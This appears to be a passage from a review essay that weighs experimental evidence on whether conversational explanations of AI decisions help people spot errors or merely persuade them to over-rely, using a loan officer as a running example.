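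Other evidence on understanding is mixed. Mindlin and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which people who received several kinds of explanation together did not understand a model significantly better. Researchers had tested only one of the systems in the 2025 review with an objective task, a treasure hunt by a person and a robot. The robot's explanations did not significantly improve performance, and fewer than a third of the participants felt the need to ask for one. The 2025 review covers publications up to February 2023, so it misses most systems built on recent language models. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies of interactive explanations, describes the evidence of their benefits as unclear. The income experiment is good evidence, though only from one experiment, that choosing questions can help lay people understand a simple model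 of a familiar subject.

### Whether understanding reveals errors

In the income experiment, Mindlin and colleagues scored participants on whether they could predict the model's output, whether or not that output was correct. A participant who had learned the model perfectly would have predicted its mistakes too and got full marks. If participants had also said whether they thought the model was right about each person, the researchers could have calculated d′ to see whether the dialogue helped them spot errors. The experiment therefore supports only the premise that asking questions improves understanding.

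A person can understand how a model makes decisions and still be unable to spot any of its errors. Suppose the loan officer learns that the bank's system refuses everyone whose credit history is shorter than two years. He can now predict these refusals, but to find the wrong ones he needs information the rule leaves out, such as which applicants have paid their rent on time for ten years.

Supporters can reply that people often have knowledge that the model lacks. Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined conversation about a model that predicts lung cancer. The user asks why the model rates a group of 15 women over 65 as high risk. Smoking counted most, but living in a large city counted too. The role of the city surprises the user, and the system reports that changing this input can reverse the prediction for 4 of the women.

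The follow-up question narrows a vague suspicion down to four predictions that depend on a doubtful reason, which a static list of important features would not have done. But the four predictions may still be correct. City air might raise the risk, or the women might be at high risk because of factors the model does not use. To find out, the user needs medical knowledge or a record of what happened to similar patients.

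TalkToModel can supply part of such a record. In the diabetes conversation, the user asks which patients over 30 the model typically gets wrong. One answer describes a group of 53 patients defined by a higher BMI, lower glucose and a measure of family history. The model was wrong for 33 of them (62.3%). Reversing its prediction for the whole group would have corrected those 33 errors and introduced 20 new ones.

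This answer bears directly on trustworthiness, and a lay person can use it without knowing any medicine. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system searched the data for places where the model fails. Some of the pattern may be chance, and the model may do better on new patients of the same kind. Two other groups in the same reply contain only eight and two patients. The system also needs to know the true outcomes, which a bank does not have for applicants it refused. Slack and colleagues did not test whether seeing these error patterns helped anyone decide when to rely on the model.

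Mindlin and colleagues mention one experiment that comes closer to the missing test. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek asked participants to judge whether a model's predictions were correct. They recognised incorrect predictions better with a series of explanations than with a single one. However, the participants were specialists in the subject, and they saw the explanations in a fixed order instead of asking questions. The experiment supports the link between understanding and spotting errors for people who already know what a correct answer should look like, but it did not test whether lay people would benefit too.

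### Whether seeing an error changes trust

Someone who learns enough to recognise a bad decision may still not act on it. In the income experiment, the dialogue group understood the model better but didn't feel that they did. An officer like this might notice that a refusal looks odd and still defer to the system, because he doesn't realise that his judgement has improved. With TalkToModel, by contrast, 78% of the healthcare workers said they were more confident in their answers than with the dashboard. They had good reason to be, since their answers were more often correct, but they were confident about facts about the model rather than its diagnoses.

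Supporters also disagree about whether dialogue should raise or lower trust. Lakkaraju and colleagues think a dialogue that exposes bad reasoning should lower it. Madumal and colleagues (2018) present explanation as a way to generate trust, and practitioners in *Questioning the AI* reported that product teams often worry about users trusting too little. If a bank's designers judge a dialogue by how much trust it produces, they will count it as a failure when the applicant correctly concludes that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

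*Questioning the AI* notes that in earlier studies, explanations had mixed effects on trust and acceptance, even when they improved understanding. Such findings cannot settle the third premise unless researchers also record whether the AI's advice was right, as He and colleagues did in their loan approval trial.

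## The case that dialogue persuades more than it informs

Critics of guided dialogue expect people who question an AI to accept more of its decisions, including the wrong ones, even when its answers are true and no one means to deceive. They argue that people take a clear, fluent explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and come away feeling that they understand it better than they do.

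Suppose the loan officer asks why the bank's system refused an applicant. The chatbot replies at once that her short credit history counted most, followed by the size of the loan. This sounds like how bankers think, and the officer now has a reason he could repeat to her. He has learned nothing new about whether she would repay, but having a reason can feel much like having checked the decision.

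A fluent reply is poor evidence of competence, because the software can explain a wrong refusal as smoothly as a correct one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that such explanations often come from a second, simpler model or from estimates of how much each detail matters. They leave out some of what the original model does, since an explanation that captured everything would be the model itself. An officer who finds the explanation plausible is therefore judging something other than the model whose advice he follows.

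The officer can also believe he understands how something works better than he does, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* that researchers often blame this illusion for overreliance on AI, because users who have received an explanation overestimate how well they understand the model. The illusion could also end a dialogue early, since an officer who thinks he has understood sees no reason to ask another question.

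Supporters and critics of dialogue can both expect people to accept more correct advice after asking questions. But people should accept wrong advice less often if dialogue informs them, and more often if it mainly persuades them.

### Explained errors and highlighted words

Signs that explanations can persuade people to trust automation appeared long before people could chat with an AI. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported three studies in which students judged whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased students' trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

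Explaining why an aid makes errors led students to rely on aids they should have doubted. Although the explanation admitted a weakness, it may have worked as an excuse, because a mistake with a known cause looks like an exception. The explanation was useful when the aid was reliable, because it kept students from giving up on a good tool. But a general reason for errors doesn't show students which slides the aid gets wrong.

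Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for the same effect in people's decisions. Many earlier studies had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice, but in the studies they compared, the AI alone would have been more accurate. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. People could have improved simply by following such an AI more often.

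Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the recommendation. Participants earned money for each correct answer and, on the reviews, a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

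On the beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks. Although the averages changed little, participants who saw an explanation of the recommended answer on the beer reviews and the test questions did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

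The test questions came close to an experiment in pure persuasion. No software at the time could produce reasonable explanations for the answers, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher shortened a textbook's explanations for the correct answers. The textbook didn't argue for wrong answers, so the researcher wrote an argument for each one in the same tone. Participants who received a wrong recommendation therefore read a well-written case for it. A modern language model can produce such a case for almost any answer.

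In the book review task, by contrast, participants who saw highlighted words did about 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these errors were too obvious to miss, since most people judged the same reviews correctly without help. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so they may also have noticed how often the AI was wrong and begun to ignore it. In the survey afterward, participants in this task were the most likely to say they had ignored the AI.

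Bansal and colleagues also tested less one-sided explanations, which highlighted the best evidence for the opposite verdict as well when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped. But doubting the AI isn't enough if people can't find the right answer themselves, and participants' overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

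Many participants still liked the explanations. Among those who judged beer reviews, 70% of the people shown two-sided highlights chosen by a person instead of the software found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was 16 points for the book reviews and 18 for the test questions. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, which is a reason not to judge a dialogue by asking people whether it helped.

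### The loan experiment

Participants in these studies could not ask the AI questions. A study by He and colleagues compared dialogue with another way of presenting the same kinds of explanation. Its participants each judged ten loan applications, and the AI was right on seven. It wrongly classed two applicants as not creditworthy and one as creditworthy. The researchers selected these cases from a larger set, and the model was highly confident in two of the three errors. In a pilot without AI advice, 20 people got about 60% of the ten loans right. Participants could therefore do better by following the AI, but would get three loans wrong if they followed it every time.

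He and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 61 or 62:

- No explanation: these participants saw only the AI's prediction.
- Dashboard: they could open five kinds of explanation through tabs on the screen.
- Menu dialogue: they got the same five kinds by choosing questions in a chat window.
- Evaluative dialogue: the chatbot also steered them toward the three details they had named as most important for their own first decision, and compared these with the model's explanation.
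- Language-model dialogue: they could type any question, and agents built on GPT-4 answered with the help of the five explanation methods.

| | Agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Menu dialogue | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Evaluative dialogue | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
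| Language-model dialogue | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

All four groups given explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the group given none, and kept significantly fewer of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. The evidence of a benefit is weaker. Only the menu dialogue group had a significantly higher RAIR than the group without explanations, and the RAIR test across all five groups (p = 0.026) missed the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set for testing four hypotheses. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059).

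The dashboard produced most of the overreliance without any conversation, so dialogue can't be the only cause. The dashboard raised agreement by 12 points and halved RSR. Neither the menu dialogue nor the evaluative dialogue differed significantly from it on any of these measures. Only the language-model dialogue did, with an RSR of 0.11 against the dashboard's 0.29. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interactive explanations make people accept more advice, but much weaker evidence that conversation adds to the effect.

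RSR is a shaky measure here. The AI made only three errors, so each participant's score depends on three decisions at most, and on none if the participant had made the same three mistakes at the start. Agreement and accuracy cover all ten loans. Because each loan had only two possible answers, these two figures also imply how much correct and wrong advice each group accepted in the end:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
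|---|---|---|
| No explanation | about 76% | about 70% |
| Dashboard | about 86% | about 85% |
| Menu dialogue | about 90% | about 87% |
| Evaluative dialogue | about 85% | about 85% |
| Language-model dialogue | about 87% | about 93% |

Without explanations, participants could barely tell correct advice from wrong advice, and none of the interfaces changed this. With explanations, they accepted more of both, which is consistent with a lower threshold for accepting advice. The language-model group accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice, but there were only three wrong predictions, so this may be due to those particular loans.

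Accepting more advice was defensible, since a participant who followed the AI on every loan would have got 70% right, more than any group did, though they would have caught none of its errors. By these figures, participants rejected about 30% of the AI's errors when they had no explanations, 15% with the dashboard and 7% with the language-model dialogue.

He and colleagues conclude that the dashboard and the dialogues worked as persuasive technology, and that the language model strengthened the effect. The second conclusion needs more caution, because the researchers added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The language-model group also used a different mix of explanations. Its members called up the chart showing how a detail affects creditworthiness in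 general 3.6 times on average, compared with 13.5 times in the menu dialogue, and made more use of what-if, counterfactual and feature importance answers. The group's low RSR could come from this mix of explanations as well as from more fluent replies.

The 61 participants in the language-model group sent 1,946 messages, or about three per loan. Roughly 40% were questions that the interface had suggested. Besides asking for explanations and exchanging greetings, participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, for example on whether an application was creditworthy. An officer who asks this is seeking a second recommendation instead of examining the first. If the chatbot bases its reply on explanations of the first prediction, the officer may mistake that reply for independent support.

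Haste doesn't seem to explain the overreliance. Participants without explanations spent 22 minutes on the study, those with the dashboard 34, those with the menu dialogue 52 and those with the language model 62. Participants may have spent some of the extra time waiting for replies. Still, the people who spent the longest were no more accurate than the rest.

### What participants understood and trusted

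He and colleagues write in their abstract that dialogue gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did. Their hypothesis tests don't support this claim.

In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated how well they understood the important features and the system, and whether their understanding had improved over the ten loans. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups using the dashboard, the menu dialogue and the evaluative dialogue. As a more objective measure, the researchers compared the three details that each participant named as most important with the model's actual ranking. The language-model group did significantly worse on this measure than the other three groups with explanations. The researchers report that the results did not support their hypothesis about understanding.

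The researchers measured trust with three scales from a questionnaire. The interface had no significant effect on two of them, which covered the AI's reliability and trust in general. On the third, which covered how understandable and predictable the AI was, the dashboard, menu and evaluative groups all scored higher than the group without explanations, but did not differ significantly from one another. The menu and evaluative groups scored marginally higher than the dashboard group. The researchers call this partial support for their hypothesis that dialogue raises trust more than the dashboard does, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

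The language-model group tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, though again not significantly. Yet its members abandoned the most correct answers. If the language model persuaded them, it did so without making them feel more trusting. A bank that surveyed its officers about their trust in the system would not have learned that they were abandoning correct answers.

### Whether the illusion of understanding is to blame

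He and colleagues blame the overreliance on the illusion of explanatory depth. Their evidence is a set of correlations that the illusion would produce. Participants who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features agreed with the AI more often (a correlation of 0.25) and kept fewer of their own correct answers (−0.29), but they were not noticeably more accurate (0.05). The study did not measure the illusion directly, which would have required comparing how well each person thought they understood with a test of their understanding.

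Personality could also produce this pattern. Participants who were more inclined to trust automated systems in general felt that they understood more (0.34) and kept fewer of their correct answers (−0.19). This inclination may lead people both to give higher ratings and to accept the AI's advice more readily, without either causing the other.

Actual knowledge of the model was also associated with overreliance. Participants whose three most important details more closely matched the model's ranking were more accurate overall (0.33), but they kept fewer of their own correct answers (−0.30, almost the same as for felt understanding). An illusion of understanding can't explain this, because these participants did know more about what the model used.

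Part of this correlation may come from how the researchers measured knowledge. A participant who adopts the model's criteria as his own scores high and will usually reach the model's decision, even when it is wrong. But this is also a real danger for the loan officer. If he learns from the dialogue that a short credit history counts heavily, he may start to weigh it heavily himself. He then understands the system better but is less likely to notice when it is wrong about an applicant. Supporters of dialogue assume that people who understand a model can judge it independently, but the participants who understood this one better seem to have become more likely to agree with it.

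Dialogue also doesn't always make people overestimate how well they understand. In the income experiment by Mindlin and colleagues, people learned more from a dialogue than from a report but didn't feel that they had. However, they chose their questions from a fixed list, and He and colleagues think that a language model's polished replies make the illusion of understanding worse. That would fit a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raise people's confidence even when the answers are no more accurate.

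*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) offers a small illustration. Participants used a chat assistant and a dashboard, both offering the same explanation methods, to explore a model that predicts heart disease and is right about 80% of the time. The researchers recruited ten people but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The other five worked or studied in health-related fields, and included a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student. None was a machine learning specialist, but they weren't lay people on the medical question.

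The chat assistant did help participants find information. Four of the five correctly identified the detail that had most influenced the prediction for a particular patient. With the dashboard, all five instead named the detail that mattered most across all patients, because the dashboard showed the two rankings side by side and they were easy to confuse. Participants also found the chat easier and clearer and felt they understood it better, each by a median of two points on a five-point scale. Their median trust in the two tools was the same.

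None of the tasks asked participants to decide whether a prediction was wrong, so the comparison can't show whether the chat assistant would have helped them catch errors or led them to accept more. It does show that someone can feel comfortable with a system and still be mistaken about what it is. When asked which model made the predictions, one participant named the language model that ran the chat. The predictions actually came from a decision tree, a simple model that works like a flow chart. Like all the others, this participant rated the chat at least as understandable as the dashboard.

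With five people, this is little more than an anecdote. But the mistake matters, because anyone who credits the diagnosis to the language model may take its fluent writing as evidence that the diagnosis is accurate. Barbu and colleagues suggest keeping the diagnosis and the language model visibly apart on the screen. They had already taken one precaution that He and colleagues did not describe for their agents. The language model in the chat never received the results of the explanation methods. The software displayed them in prewritten templates, so the language model could not embellish them, though it could still misinterpret a question.

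### People who beat a faulty model

Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify what an AI produces instead of explaining it afterward, but they also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 systems that explain AI decisions. The review found that explanations that adapt through interaction with the user helped people's understanding most, and that few of the systems offered them. Supporters of dialogue could therefore argue that most of the explanations that disappointed researchers were the wrong kind. The loan experiment weakens this argument, because its participants could interact with the explanations and still accepted most of the AI's errors.

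Kruschel and colleagues offer a better reply, because they tested whether people could correct a model that had serious faults. They recruited 42 people whose jobs involved decisions in areas such as marketing or operations. The task was to predict how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from factors such as temperature, wind and time of day. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, and it had learned implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

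Participants first practised on 16 cases. For each one, they saw the model's prediction and charts of how much each detail had raised or lowered it, then entered their own prediction. Afterward they learned how far off they and the model had been. During practice, half could question an assistant based on a language model, and the other half could read a fixed set of questions and answers. Participants then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance, for a bonus of up to £8.

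On the new cases, the model's predictions were off by an average of 121 bicycles and the participants' by 99 (p < 0.001). The participants had seen the flawed model's advice and explanations but did not simply defer to it. People can therefore see a model's explanations and still be healthily sceptical of it, contrary to the strongest version of the persuasion argument.

The conversation itself brought no measurable benefit:

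| | Conversation | Fixed questions and answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 | – |
| Questions about how the model works, share correct | 50% | 47% | 20% |
| Questions about where it goes wrong, share correct | 34% | 31% | 17% |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change this much, because the differences were small, but that is too confident for a preliminary study with 42 people. Judging by the test statistic for the average error, the data are compatible with conversation improving predictions by about 10 bicycles or worsening them by about 15. The participants' advantage over the model was only 21 bicycles, so the study could have missed a worthwhile effect in either direction.

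The experiment also can't show that the explanations helped people beat the model. Every participant saw the charts and had some form of assistance, so there is no comparison group that went without. Participants had other advantages. The researchers told them beforehand that the model was imperfect and that the bicycle company had had trouble with inaccurate predictions. The model predicted half of the practice cases badly, so its faults were hard to overlook. Participants also got feedback on every practice case, so they could learn to lower the model's predictions for windy days without reading the explanations.

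The subject also helped, because people know from experience that few cyclists go out in a gale and can reject a prediction that implies otherwise. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether participants understood the model, used their common sense about cycling, or picked up rules of thumb from the feedback. The low scores on where the model goes wrong suggest that many participants corrected errors they could not have described. The researchers plan a larger study that includes a group without assistance and varies the charts and the feedback separately.

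Feedback alone is probably not enough to protect people from a persuasive explanation. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every review whether they had been right, but explanations still led people to accept wrong verdicts on the beer reviews. Explanations did no such harm on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's errors without help. The bicycle model's errors were similarly obvious. This comparison across experiments is loose, but it suggests that explanations persuade most where people cannot recognise an error from their own knowledge.

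Loans are hard to judge. Participants in the pilot by He and colleagues judged them only slightly better than chance. Loan officers also get feedback slowly, perhaps a year or two after approving a loan, and get none on the applicants they refuse.

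## The case that the system should question the user

In the loan experiment, people could ask the AI about its predictions and still accepted most of its errors. Some researchers would instead have the system question the person. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a common diagnosis of overreliance, which is that people given a recommendation with an explanation may rely on the recommendation and give the explanation little thought. A clearer explanation would not help such people much, but a dialogue that made them reason before accepting an answer might.

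Suppose the loan officer opens the file of an applicant the bank's system has decided to refuse. The bank could hide the refusal until he has entered his own decision. The system could ask him whether a short credit history really makes this applicant a bad risk, instead of telling him that it does. It could show him the evidence for and against the decision he is leaning towards. Or it could wait until he seems to trust it too much, then slow him down or show him a reason why the refusal might be wrong.

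Any of these could make him reject more wrong refusals. But if he rejects correct refusals just as often, he has only become less willing to accept any refusal, and his judgement hasn't improved.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for design features that make people think about a decision instead of just agreeing with the AI. The typical example is requiring users to give their own answer before they see the AI's. A loan officer who has already decided to approve a loan will notice if the system recommends rejecting it, and can compare his reasons with the ones the system gives.

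Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a simulated AI so they could control its accuracy. They found that people who had to think first relied on wrong advice significantly less than people who saw the recommendation and explanation straight away, but also had a significantly worse experience.

Other experiments are less encouraging. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, deciding before seeing the system's prediction led people to accept more wrong predictions. In the loan experiment everyone decided first, and even the group without explanations accepted about 70% of the wrong advice. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the prediction immediately, so deciding first may have helped a little, but it was clearly not enough. Deciding first protects people only if they have some reason to stand by their answer, and someone who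 judges loans barely better than chance has little reason to do so when the system seems more competent.

People also generally dislike receiving AI support after they have already made a decision, according to evidence cited by Buçinca and colleagues, who suggest that the AI may then seem like a micromanager who keeps pointing out flaws. In their own experiment, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation before choosing and others only afterward. Neither accuracy nor learning differed significantly between the two groups, but those who had to choose first felt less competent and less autonomous. A loan officer with forty files to clear might enter any answer just to see the recommendation, without committing himself to it.

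### Being asked instead of told

The system can also turn its explanation into a question. Instead of telling the officer, "Her credit history is short, so she is likely to default," it might ask, "If her credit history is short, does it follow that she is likely to default?" The question contains the same information but leaves the officer to judge whether the conclusion follows.

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it gave causal explanations. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues cite this result as evidence that questions designed to prompt reasoning can help people recognise flawed claims.

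This is encouraging, because lay people can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow even if they know little about the subject. But a refusal can be wrong without containing a logical mistake. If the bank has recorded the wrong date for the applicant's first account, the argument from her short history may be valid but start from a false premise. The officer can then reason carefully about the question and still agree with the refusal.

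*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how questions affect people. The researchers asked 20 trained mechanical engineers to design a bracket for a ship's engine with software that generates designs from the user's specifications. The engineers knew the software but had not used its AI feature. Three groups had a voice assistant controlled by a hidden human operator, and a fourth group worked without one. Each finished bracket was scored out of five, based on criteria such as whether it was strong enough and left room for the bolts.

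| Support (five engineers per group) | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.0 |
| Planning and sketching, with suggestions | 3.2 |
| Support of an expert's own choosing | 3.4 |
| None | 1.0 |

The groups are too small to rank the three kinds of support, but every engineer without support scored 1, and nearly all the others scored higher. In the questions-only group, the assistant refused to give direct answers. One engineer had set up the forces on the bracket the wrong way round and corrected them after the assistant asked which side would hold the engine.

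Questions also did harm. The assistant later asked the same engineer what would happen if the forces were set up incorrectly. The engineer took this as a reason to doubt a setting that was now correct, and changed it for the worse. The assistant asked another engineer to explain a setting that was wrong, and explaining it made the engineer more convinced of the mistaken assumption behind it.

The engineer who changed a correct setting may have assumed that nobody asks such a question without a reason. Others also treated questions as hints. One participant said afterward that a question about servicing the bracket "was basically telling me that I needed to leave some clearance". In 11 of 118 cases, participants answered an open question with something like "Yeah, you are right." They had good reason to treat questions as hints, because the operator could see their screens and had instructions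 to look for mismatches between their settings and the design brief. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from the operator's knowledge, which the questions conveyed to the engineers.

The bank's system cannot give such hints about its own errors, because if it could detect that this refusal was wrong, it would presumably not refuse. It will question the officer about correct refusals as well as wrong ones, and if he takes each question as a sign of an error, he will overturn correct refusals.

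A chatbot can avoid giving wrong advice by giving none. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (*Trust by Design*, 2026) built such a chatbot for students who want to reflect on their social and emotional skills. A student reads about a difficult situation at university and writes down how they would react. The software describes the student's strengths and weaknesses, and the chatbot then asks one open question at a time, based only on what the student has written. This is called Socratic dialogue.

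Hassan and colleagues tested the chatbot with four students. The three who had the dialogue gave the system an average score of 1.50 on a user experience questionnaire, and the one who did not gave it 0. The researchers also interviewed the students and concluded that limiting what a system will say can make people's trust match its abilities.

The pilot cannot support this conclusion, because it did not measure trust, reliance or accuracy. The dialogue gave students no right or wrong advice to follow. The software's assessment of their skills could have been wrong, but the researchers did not report how accurate it was or whether students believed it. Some of the interview evidence suggests the opposite. One student said that the bot tells you that you think correctly whether you do or not, though Hassan and colleagues list this comment as evidence that the bot does not flatter.

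### Evidence for and against one's own answer

In Tim Miller's 2023 proposal for "evaluative AI", the system acts as a critic, showing how the evidence bears on the user's provisional view. If a loan officer is inclined to approve a loan, the system might list the applicant's steady salary in favour, and her short credit history and the size of the loan against. If he then considers refusing, he can see how the same evidence supports or weakens that choice. The system doesn't have to show a recommendation, and if it shows none, the officer can't simply copy it.

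Buçinca and colleagues mention a test in which users could repeatedly revise their hypothesis and see which evidence supported or contradicted each version. Users seemed to mind this less than receiving a fixed critique after they had decided. That removes one objection to cognitive forcing, but it doesn't show whether users made better decisions.

The evidence on reliance is mixed. The evaluative dialogue in the loan experiment did not reduce overreliance, but this was a partial test of Miller's idea because participants still saw the AI's prediction. In fact-checking, explanations that argued both for and against a claim made people rely less on a language model's wrong verdicts, according to Buçinca and colleagues. They also cite studies in which a second opinion, or the AI's two most likely answers instead of one, reduced overreliance in certain situations. In the experiments by Bansal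 and colleagues, two-sided highlights made people doubt the AI more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

People can weigh both sides only if they have some idea of how much each item should count. The officer may see that the salary favors the applicant and the short history counts against her, and still not know which matters more. The system also can't list evidence it doesn't have, such as rent payments that the bank never recorded.

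### Intervening when trust looks too high

The techniques described so far take up the officer's time on every file, including those he would have judged well without them. A system could instead intervene only when his trust is unusually high or low. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people who had at least an undergraduate degree and answered school science questions, and with doctors who diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms.

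Each participant worked through 30 problems. They chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their own. Afterward they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was simulated. In one version its confidence matched its accuracy, and it was right 71% of the time. In another version, which only the lay people used, it was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

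Participants' latest trust rating predicted what they did on the next problem. When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the AI did at these moments. When trust was below 5, participants saw a few sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, they saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. GPT-4o, a language model, had written both kinds of text in advance. Each group had either 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

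The counterarguments reduced overreliance at moments of high trust by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell further, by 19% to 36%. In at least one of the three settings, participants must therefore have accepted less wrong advice and also rejected less correct advice. Greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more correct advice too. Counterarguments helped less when participants saw them on every problem. With the overconfident AI, showing them every time left participants worse off at moments of high trust than showing none.

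The counterarguments may have worked partly because GPT-4o was more accurate than the simulated AI. The researchers decided at random when the AI would be wrong, but they used GPT-4o to generate reasons against each answer, and it probably produced better reasons against the wrong ones. A bank with a more accurate model would use it to make the decisions, so it would not have a better one to generate the counterarguments.

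Another test came closer to this situation. Sixty participants received advice on the science questions from a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which reasoned through each question ten times and gave its most frequent answer. For half of them, the assistant adapted to how much they trusted it. When a participant's trust was high, the assistant showed them one of its own lines of reasoning that had led to the other answer, if there was one.

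| When participants first disagreed with the AI | Standard assistant | Trust-adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are sizeable improvements, and the model needed no outside knowledge to produce the counterarguments. But the assistant encouraged doubtful people to accept more advice and trusting people to accept less. Those shifts alone would improve the first two rows, so these rows do not show that people became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

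Comparing high-trust answers instead of participants is also a problem, because participants were randomly assigned to an assistant but their own ratings determined which answers counted as high trust. An assistant that argues against itself may change those ratings, and people who still report high trust after several counterarguments may differ from those who report it without having seen any.

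On the science questions, a pause also helped. People whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before deciding. This reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, although it gave them no new information. The result supports the idea that some overreliance comes from haste, even though haste did not seem to explain it in the loan experiment. When participants' trust was low, showing them a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" made no difference.

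The method is hard to use outside an experiment. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few loan officers would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction instead, such as using the AI's recent accuracy, but none reliably identified moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer right after each decision, but a loan officer does not.

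A high trust rating can also be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. If the bank's system were right 99% of the time, an officer who rated his trust at 9 out of 10 might have good reason to, and counterarguments could lead him away from correct decisions. The method can also be abused. A bank that used only the half that reassures doubtful officers could persuade them just when they hesitate. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

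The easiest way to lower trust is to tell people to be sceptical, as chatbots do when they warn that they can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. Participants sorted geometric figures according to unknown rules, or decided whether pictures were real or fake. They did this once alone and once with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice became much less accurate for part of the experiment. One group received neutral information about the AI, while the other was told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice critically.

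The sceptical group performed worse, although the researchers had expected the instruction to protect people against the bad advice. A general warning does not show which advice is wrong, so people who take it seriously may also reject advice that would have helped them. The instruction also made no difference to how participants' stated trust developed. Trust rose in both groups after the advice got worse.

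### Questions about what the user wants

Many AI assistants already ask questions before they answer, but these questions help the system choose an answer rather than make the user examine whether it is right. For example, a bank's chatbot might ask an applicant whether she prefers low monthly payments or a short repayment period so that it can recommend a suitable loan.

Zheng and colleagues studied these clarifying questions in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant made three everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Every task had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about preferences that the requirements left open, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves.

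Each participant received three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. Participants who had answered the questions accepted more answers unchanged, both correct and wrong. The last two columns show the measures from signal detection theory, calculated from these averages.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
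| No questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two clarifying questions | 76% | 52% | 0.66 | −0.38 |

Participants' ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones hardly changed, but they accepted both much more readily. They also spent an average of 55 seconds reading the answers instead of 81. Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the answers now matched their preferences, giving them less reason to ask for changes. But this doesn't explain why they accepted more answers that broke a stated requirement.

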